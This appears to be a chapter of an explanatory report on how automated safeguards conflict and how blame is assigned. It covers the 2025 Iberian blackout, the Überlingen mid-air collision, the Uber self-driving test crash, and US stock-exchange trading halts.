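The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommended that renewable plants adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible, that Spain keep to the 420 kV limit, that grid operators check plants' protection settings, and that small solar systems stay connected through short periods of high voltage. The technology for all this exists, but the recommendations are voluntary, and monitoring whether they are followed was outside the panel's mandate.

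The panel also wanted shunt reactors to switch automatically. This would remove the delay that mattered on 28 April, but it would add another automated enforcement system. A controller that reacted to every voltage dip might disconnect reactors during an oscillation, as the operators did, but faster. It could average the voltage over, say, half a minute to ignore five-second swings. But only 20 seconds passed between the first and third large losses, so such a controller would have had to act on the slower voltage rise in the minute before them.

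There had been some warning signs. At a hearing recorded by the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, a speaker showed that disconnections of generators and consumers had increased 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023, and pointed to overvoltage disconnections on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout. The panel recommended that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, because wrong settings can go unnoticed while the rest of the grid absorbs the loss.

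### Competing explanations

The panel found no single cause and said its report did not assign liability or responsibility to anyone. Euronews (2026) reported that ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, spoke of "a perfect storm of multiple factors". A representative of Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, told the Congreso de los Diputados that the panel had not interpreted the applicable rules either. The panel's remarks about settings that diverged from requirements are therefore technical findings, and the authorities are responsible for deciding whether a company broke the law.

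In its June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica blamed the blackout on power plants that had disconnected incorrectly and on conventional plants that had failed to absorb the required reactive power. It said its own planning had been correct and had assumed that every plant would follow the rules. A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) still described that planning as correct and compliant.

The power companies blamed Red Eléctrica's planning, according to Reuters' *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says* (2025). On the evening of 27 April, a power station in Andalusia that Red Eléctrica had scheduled for the next day became unavailable. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but concluded in the morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. At an April 2026 hearing with the head of Iberdrola España, one of the largest power companies, a speaker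 said several firms had warned Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and on the morning it happened, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados.

The government put some of the blame on both sides. It attributed the blackout to overvoltage with several contributing factors and said the system had too little voltage control. Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible, said earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025).

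Red Eléctrica is entitled to expect companies to obey the rules, but its job is to keep the grid running even when some don't. If it could see that large plants often fell short on reactive power, it had reason to plan for that, which weakens its defence. The companies' argument has a similar weakness, because poor planning by the operator does not excuse a protection setting that broke the rules. This is a case of many hands, in which each party can point to a real failure by another.

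Evidence was also much harder to gather than at Amazon. Gouverneur reported significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generation and local network companies. The government's committee relied on voluntary cooperation, and it asked the 67 parties it had consulted for permission to publish their information. According to the report by Gobierno de España, only one agreed, six asked for confidentiality, three wanted to approve the content first, and 57 gave no express permission.

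The panel had its own credibility problem. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) shows that the panel's members included staff from Red Eléctrica and the CNMC. Spanish power companies objected to the grid operators' presence. Cortinas replied that the investigation needed their expertise and that no single operator had undue influence. Experts from two unaffected operators, in Austria and Hungary, led the investigation.

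### The regulator's proceedings

The CNMC decides who broke the rules. On 17 April 2026 it announced one case against Red Eléctrica and 19 others concerning power plants, including installations of Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands investigations into 2025 blackout with 35 new sanctions* reports that the CNMC opened 35 more cases a week later, 19 of them against Iberdrola. Later counts range from about fifty to around a hundred, the figure given in Renovables Verdes' *The CNMC increases the number of sanctioning proceedings for the electricity blackout*.

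Only three cases allege very serious offences. According to Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations*, they are against Red Eléctrica, against the company that manages the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants, and against Iberdrola, which operates the Cofrentes plant. Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* reports that Red Eléctrica is accused of failing to carry out its functions as operator. Renovables Verdes puts the possible fines at up to 60 million euros or a percentage of annual business.

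The proceedings may not settle who caused the blackout. CNMC (2026) stated that the alleged breaches do not in themselves mean the companies caused it, and that some of the cases concern conduct on other days. A company could therefore pay a fine for a faulty setting that made no difference on 28 April, while another that contributed to the cascade could owe nothing because its plant disconnected at a voltage the rules allowed.

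The first fines are likely to be small. On 3 December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC had calculated them and was preparing to send them to the companies. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported that they are for minor infringements, with a maximum of 600,000 euros. El Español adds that the CNMC could downgrade some charges from serious to minor. In June, as the CNMC president's term ended, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) had put the total fines at stake at 558 million euros.

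The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The most serious cases may take up to 18 months, so decisions on those opened in April 2026 could come as late as October 2027.

The CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica in a report of 30 September 2026. The report judged the restoration of power "swift and effective" but found that nobody had fully tested the process beforehand and that some power stations in the contingency plans were unavailable when needed (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

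In November the CNMC also cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84% because of forecasting errors and a surge in the use of gas to stabilise the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The cut was not a penalty for the blackout. But if the CNMC fines Red Eléctrica for having too little voltage control on 28 April, the company will have lost money both for doing too little to stabilise the grid and for using too much gas to do it.

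None of these penalties would compensate the people who lost power. In May 2026 a Spanish consumers' organisation was helping customers of the main energy companies to claim compensation, according to the newspaper Sur in English. A customer claiming against a particular company might have to show that its conduct caused the loss. Neither the panel's report nor the CNMC's charges establish this.

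## The Überlingen mid-air collision of 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided above Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two planes died, 52 of them children. The conflict was more direct than in Spain, where protection devices undermined each other through the voltage they shared. An air traffic controller ordered the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seven seconds later an automatic system in their cockpit instructed them to climb.

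One of the two conflicting authorities was therefore a human. The automatic system was not strictly an enforcer either, because its orders took effect only if the pilots carried them out. The case still shows what can happen when two authorities give orders to the same crew and the crew has no clear rule for choosing between them.

### How two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

The cockpit system was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last safeguard against collision when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. It needs no ground equipment. Each unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and calculates their distance from the time the reply takes. Every second, it recalculates the time until each one will be at its closest.

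According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, TCAS warns a crew at cruising height of other traffic 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an order to climb or descend, if the aircraft would otherwise pass too close.

The two units must not pick the same direction, so the first to choose transmits its choice and the other takes the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number reverses its choice. This precedence rule between machines works even though the number is arbitrary, because it only has to make exactly one unit change.

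The Boeing was slightly lower than the Tupolev, by about 50 feet at most. TCAS therefore instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, so that their paths would not cross. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the two aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the instructions.

### The last minute

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of Skyguide, a Swiss company that managed this part of German airspace from its Zurich centre. One controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines. The controller was also busy with a delayed Airbus and a faulty backup telephone.

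Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. To keep the required separation, the Zurich controller had to order a descent by 21:33:49 UTC (23:33:49 local time), but he gave the order a minute later.

| Time | What happened | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | 9.9 |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | 8.5 |
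| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend; TCAS orders them to climb and the Boeing to descend | 7.1 |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev | 5.7 |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster | 4.3 |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it | 2.5 |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster | 1.5 |
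| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | 0 |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order ended the discussion. The controller's first order had come seven seconds before the TCAS order, and BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

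The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any orders, because nothing transmitted them to the ground automatically. The Boeing's crew could not report their orders sooner, partly because he was using the frequency to talk to the Tupolev. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24. By then he had turned back to the Airbus, believing he had solved the problem.

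The controller's order came too late to preserve the required separation, but it would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time its path crossed the Boeing's. The table shows the four possible combinations, assuming each crew flew its manoeuvre as ordered.

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level, as the controller expected |
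|---|---|---|
| Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs | They move apart | The Tupolev passes above |
| Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | Collision | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

### What the manuals and rules required

A leaflet from the Joint Aviation Authorities, a European regulators' body, did contain the missing precedence rule. It advised pilots with conflicting instructions to follow the resolution advisory, but it had no legal force for these flights because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, belonged to that body.

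The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, had published inconsistent rules. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement" in resolving a traffic conflict. Another ICAO document warned against manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory, but the warning appeared among technical specifications. The TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicted with a controller's clearance.

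The Tupolev's operations manual had the same problem. It treated controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a resolution advisory. A crew ordered down by a controller and up by TCAS could not comply with both passages. The manual stated that a ground proximity warning prevailed over a TCAS advisory if both were issued at the same time, but it had no such rule for conflicts between TCAS and a controller.

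The rules for controllers depended on information they might not have. Under ICAO's procedures, a controller had to stop redirecting an aircraft once its pilot reported a resolution advisory. But the controller's responsibility for keeping that aircraft clear of others affected by its manoeuvre ended earlier, when the aircraft left its assigned altitude to obey TCAS. Read literally, the procedures meant that the Zurich controller unknowingly stopped being responsible for separating the two aircraft about half a minute before they collided.

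### The warning from Japan

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain obeyed the controller and the DC-10's captain obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

The two aircraft missed each other by 105 to 165 metres horizontally and 20 to 60 metres vertically, according to Aviation Safety Network. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission counted 677 people on board the two. The 747's last-moment evasive manoeuvre injured 100 of them.

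*JAL near collision report released* (The Japan Times, June 2001) described the contradictory orders, so the problem was public a year before Überlingen. The Japanese commission's final report asked ICAO to explicitly require compliance with resolution advisories, but it is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision.

### A fixed rule and better logic

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, and pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

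There are good reasons to favour TCAS in the last half minute. It updates every second and coordinates both aircraft, whereas a controller may be working from an old radar picture and speaking to only one crew. But TCAS can be wrong, because it relies on the altitude that the other aircraft transmits and cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. A controller might know, though the pilots might not, that a descent ordered by TCAS would lead towards such an aircraft.

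In 1,000 hypothetical encounters, a controller's order to one crew contradicts its resolution advisory, and the advisory is wrong in five. Under a fixed rule to follow the advisory, the crew goes the wrong way in those five, even if the controller has noticed the error. If crews choose for themselves and one in ten obeys the controller, about 100 aircraft will move in the same direction as the aircraft they are trying to avoid. The fixed rule is much safer overall, but its exception for danger helps only pilots who can tell that the advisory is wrong.

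The Boeing's crew followed TCAS correctly throughout, but this did not prevent the collision. Once the Tupolev was descending too, the order to descend faster reduced the height difference between the aircraft. The version of TCAS on board could reverse its orders in flight, but one of its conditions for doing so, meant to prevent frequent reversals, was that the aircraft be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS did not reverse the order.

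Engineers had developed a change to this logic, called CP 112, before the accident. Eurocontrol's simulation showed that with CP 112, TCAS would have instructed the Boeing to climb, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had complied and the Tupolev had kept descending. TCAS version 7.1 includes a later form of this change, which can detect when two aircraft at nearly the same height are moving in the same direction. European rules required version 7.1 on existing airliners from December 2015. The change reduces the risk of the precedence rule because TCAS can now adapt when one crew disobeys.

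ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces much of the hand-written logic with a table of actions that computers calculate in advance. The calculation accounts for many possible movements of the two aircraft, including late or missing responses by pilots, and balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. Standards bodies approved the version for airliners in 2018, but most airliners still use TCAS II.

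On some Airbus aircraft, beginning with the A380, the autopilot can carry out a resolution advisory itself. This makes TCAS a full enforcement system, although the pilots can still take over. Automating the response removes the delay while the crew reacts and makes them less likely to follow a contrary order out of habit, but it also leaves less time to notice a mistaken advisory.

BFU also recommended in 2004 that ICAO develop automatic transmission of resolution advisories to controllers. Some control centres now display the advisories, but no worldwide rule requires it. At Überlingen, such a display could have stopped the controller from repeating his order at 21:35:03. It could not have prevented his first order, which he had finished giving as the advisories appeared.

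### Who was held responsible

The law barred the German investigation from assigning blame or liability. The investigation identified the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes of the collision. It also identified contradictory rules and Skyguide's tolerance of single-controller night shifts as systemic causes. Skyguide received the widest criticism and accepted that it had not run its training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

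The controller, Peter Nielsen, was never tried. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision went to Nielsen's home near Zurich and killed him.

Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with manslaughter. In September 2007 the court acquitted four of them and convicted the other four, all managers, giving three suspended prison sentences and one a fine. The managers gave neither of the conflicting orders, but they were responsible for the conditions in which one controller worked alone with reduced equipment. Thompson's test fits them well because it required them to foresee only that a lone controller would sooner or later miss something, not this particular collision.

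Japanese courts ultimately held the air traffic controllers responsible. A Tokyo court acquitted the trainee and his supervisor in 2006, but an appeal court convicted both in 2008 and gave them suspended sentences. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010.

Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev, sued Germany. In July 2006, a court in Konstanz ruled that Germany was legally responsible for Skyguide's actions in German airspace and had to compensate the airline. The government appealed, but the two sides settled in 2013 before the appeal court ruled. No higher court therefore decided in this case whether a state is responsible for a foreign company that controls its airspace.

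Skyguide paid compensation to families of the dead children, and in 2011 a Swiss federal court rejected some relatives' appeals for more. Relatives also sued Honeywell and Aviation Communication & Surveillance Systems, the American companies that made TCAS. They filed first in the United States, then in Spain after an American court declined to hear the case. A Barcelona court ruled against the manufacturers in 2010, and an appeal court there ruled in 2012.

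The manufacturers then lost in Spain's highest civil court. The issues in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015) included whether compliance with aviation rules, the need for official approval, or the controllers' part in the accident excused them. The investigation had already exposed two weaknesses in the manufacturers' position. The pilots' guide was ambiguous, and a change to the reversal logic existed before the collision.

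Courts held managers, a state and manufacturers responsible, but in separate cases in three countries over more than a decade. No single court divided the loss among them. Joint and several liability eases this difficulty by letting a victim claim the whole loss from any one liable party.

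## The Uber test vehicle death of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

The car had left the factory with automatic emergency braking that might have saved Herzberg. Uber and Volvo had prevented a direct conflict like the one at Überlingen by having the factory system switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, but nothing fully replaced it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

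### Why the factory braking was off

Volvo's system, City Safety, warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. It can recognise pedestrians and cyclists. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the companies' two reasons for not running it alongside Uber's software. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands, so the companies allowed only one system to give commands.

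The NTSB's preliminary report had given a different explanation. According to Automotive Fleet, the report said that Uber kept the factory braking off to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

### How Uber's software held back its own braking

Uber limited its software to about three quarters of the braking force the car could achieve on that road. It also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software classed the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called *action suppression*. It held back its planned braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver when this pause began.

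After the pause, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking that hard to make the impact less severe.

Oddly, this design could make the car brake less hard when it had less room to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph towards a stationary obstacle. It needs about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits, though full braking could stop it in under 25. If the software recognises the obstacle 45 metres away, the car brakes and stops in time. If the software recognises it at 40 metres, it waits for a second while the car covers 20 of those metres. A collision is then even harder to avoid, so the car only slows gently. It could brake hard after the pause only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for instance because a person had started to move out of the way.

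### From detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The label alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The label changes to bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | The label returns to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
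| 1.2 | 43 | The label returns to bicycle, now directly in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40 | The pause ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The driver turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

The car lost some speed before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn. The driver braked 0.7 seconds after hitting Herzberg.

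The software detected Herzberg early but never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane.

Removing only the pause would not have helped much. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit her at just over 30 mph, because the braking would have built up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

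### What City Safety would have done

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. Its City Safety system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver didn't react, the car avoided her in 17 simulations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

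Volvo chose the runs to cover a range of possible movements, not according to how likely each one was, so these results do not mean that she had an 85% chance of escaping unhurt. Volvo was also testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph, at the top of the speed range in which City Safety could respond to pedestrians.

However, a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research organisation, supports the general result. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, a more cautious finding than Volvo's figures might suggest.

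### The coverage gap

City Safety was off because Uber's software was driving. Uber's software held back its braking partly because a person was supposed to intervene. As a result, neither system covered the situations that needed the hardest braking, which left only the safety driver to handle them.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. But the driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She had completed the route 73 times before with the software in control. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, people's tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

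Uber had also removed a safeguard against this. Until autumn 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet had made recording easier and using one person per car let Uber run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the video.

### Other ways to combine the systems

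Two braking commands are easier to reconcile than orders to climb and descend, because a car can apply the stronger one. The simplest alternative would have been to let either system brake. In Volvo's simulations, braking would then have started at 1.4 seconds, regardless of the output of Uber's software.

One drawback of running both systems is that their false alarms add up. If one brakes for no reason once every 10,000 miles and the other three times, the car does so about four times. Braking can also interfere with steering, because hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for turning. At 1.4 seconds before impact, Uber's software was planning to steer around Herzberg.

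An *arbiter*, a component or person that receives proposed actions and decides which may take effect, could have considered braking and steering together. But the result would have depended on which system's model of the road it relied on. At 1.4 seconds, Uber's software still calculated that the car could steer around the object. An arbiter that relied on that calculation would have rejected City Safety's braking command, and the steering plan would have failed 0.2 seconds later.

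Uber could also have kept City Safety as a last resort, letting it override Uber's software only when a collision was imminent. This looks like the best option for a test car, because City Safety would not have depended on the labels that Uber's software kept changing. It could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, but even that limited braking would have provided a backup when the experimental software failed.

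When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it kept City Safety's warning and emergency braking on. By then, Uber and Volvo had solved both compatibility problems between their systems. Uber had changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands take priority. The priority depends on the circumstances, which neither NTSB document specifies.

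Even keeping Volvo's warning alone could have helped, because it would have sounded 2.3 seconds before Uber's alert. This would have required the change of radar frequency, but not a rule for which system had priority over the brakes.

### The danger of false braking

Uber said it introduced the pause because its software might detect hazards that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. The concern is reasonable because a car that suddenly stops for no reason can be hit from behind.

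False alarms can outnumber real emergencies. Suppose the software wrongly detects an emergency every 1,000 miles, and a real one occurs every 100,000. The car would brake hard without cause 100 times for each real emergency. If one in 50 of those stops caused a rear-end crash, that would be two crashes for every real emergency.

Uber's crash record does not show how serious the problem was. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, but the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of these.

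The concern about false alarms is a better argument for restraining Uber's software than for switching off City Safety, which Volvo fitted as standard to cars for ordinary drivers. It also does little to justify the gentle slowdown after the one-second pause, because the software had spent that second checking for a false alarm and still calculated that a collision was coming.

Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the pause. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen at 45 mph.

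### One conviction

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person convicted. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

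The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

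Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have stopped the car and she broke a clear rule against using a phone. But Uber had good reason to expect such lapses, since its infrequent video checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. By Thompson's test, those violations gave its managers enough warning. None of them faced charges, unlike the managers at Skyguide.

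Arizona had required no application or safety plan for tests with a person in the car. Its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB published its report 20 months later, other companies could still test as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona review applications before allowing tests, and that the federal road safety agency require companies to submit safety reports, which were voluntary, and evaluate them. Pennsylvania went further than Arizona. Its July 2018 guidance called for a second person or extra driver training in tests above 25 mph, but the state did not make its permits compulsory.

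### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to settle in advance who answers for an automated car. Every vehicle authorised under the Act must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* says this will typically be the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the Act's self-driving test. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of an offence for how it drives.

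This arrangement addresses the problem of separate braking systems well. One company would have to answer for how a car like Uber's drove as a whole. It could not excuse itself by saying that its software had followed the specification and that another company had made the brakes.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez, however. According to the official *Commentary on provisions of Act*, a vehicle drives autonomously only if nobody needs to control it or monitor its surroundings. Uber's test car needed constant monitoring, so it would not have qualified, and Vasquez would have kept her ordinary legal responsibilities. The rule therefore leaves out cars at the experimental stage, when their software is likely to be least reliable.

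Compensation falls mainly under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. It requires the insurer to pay the victim first, so the victim does not have to work out which company's system failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The main exception is its permit scheme for automated passenger services, most of which came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Restrictions on advertising cars as "self-driving" take effect on 7 January 2027. The law firm CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation scheme, in the second half of 2027.

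Companies were already testing driverless cars in London and hoped to carry passengers before the end of 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The national government issues the permits, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. The committee heard concerns about cars hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres. It was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's more complex roads.

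## Trading halts on US stock exchanges

Many competing exchanges trade the same US shares at once, so no single company could answer for the whole market the way one company answers for a whole automated car under Britain's 2024 Act. Since 2013, the exchanges have followed common rules for halting trading in a share whose price moves too fast.

Exchanges halt trading automatically because some orders to sell accept any price. If a large sale uses up the offers to buy near the current price, the next order can go through far below what the share is worth, and the low price can trigger more automatic selling. A pause gives other buyers time to arrive. But if only one exchange pauses, the selling can move to another.

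### The crash of 6 May 2010

Shortly after 2:30 PM Eastern time on May 6, 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then quickly recovered. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. Others fell much further, some to one cent, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities.

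Each exchange had its own safeguards. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a share after a sharp price move, while other exchanges kept trading normally. Separately, just before 2:40, two exchanges stopped sending orders to the NYSE's sister exchange, NYSE Arca. The rules allowed this "self-help" when an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Self-help kept orders from getting stuck there but cut them off from Arca's buyers.

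Suppose an investor wants to sell 1,000 shares at any price. Buyers on one exchange would take them all at $39, but that exchange has slowed down, so the order goes to a second exchange, which has one buyer for 200 shares at $38 and only one-cent bids after that. The investor receives $7,608 instead of $39,000. Such one-cent bids did exist, because trading firms that had to quote a price at all times posted them as placeholders and never expected to trade at them.

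It is unclear how much the differing rules contributed. Some people told the agencies that NYSE's slowdowns had sent orders to exchanges with few buyers, while others said the slowdowns had brought buyers in. About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were exchange-traded funds, nearly all listed on NYSE Arca, so NYSE's slowdowns could have affected them only indirectly.

In their final report, in September 2010, the agencies put more weight on the automatic pauses built into trading firms' own systems. One firm pausing makes little difference, but when many pause at once, few buyers remain. The conflict was indirect, like the one in Spain, because each firm's efforts to protect itself made prices worse for everyone else.

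A pause did seem to work in the futures market. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange that ran the market for the main S&P 500 futures contract stopped trading for five seconds, and the price then rebounded. Unlike sellers of shares, sellers of that contract could not go to another exchange.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) reports over 20,000 cancelled trades in more than 300 securities. If a share was at $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $16 but let a sale at $16.50 stand, and the seller bore the loss. Cancellation also hurt some buyers, because a trader who bought at $16 and resold at $30 could lose the purchase and still have to deliver the shares.

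### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The exchanges introduced simple circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010. In April 2011 they proposed a replacement, the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which began operating two years later.

The plan uses a *reference price*, the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. Two data processors calculate it from trades on all exchanges, so every exchange uses the same figure. It changes only when the new average differs from the current reference price by at least 1%. Nobody may trade outside a *price band* around the reference price. For securities priced above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and widely traded funds, and 10% for most others.

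The table follows an invented $100 share with a 5% band.

| Time | What happens | Permitted prices |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The reference price is $100 | $95 to $105 |
| 11:02:00 | Heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $95, and a *limit state* begins | $95 to $105 |
| 11:02:15 | Sellers are still asking $95, so the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause everywhere | None |
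| 11:07:15 | The listing exchange holds an auction, which sets a price of $92 | $87.40 to $96.60 |

The limit state would have ended without a pause if, within 15 seconds, buyers had bought all the shares offered at $95 or the sellers had withdrawn them. Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states.

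The plan limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. If the share lost a dollar a minute, with trades spread evenly, the five-minute average would stay about $2.50 above the current price, and the band would keep moving down. The share could fall from $100 to $80 in 20 minutes without a trading pause.

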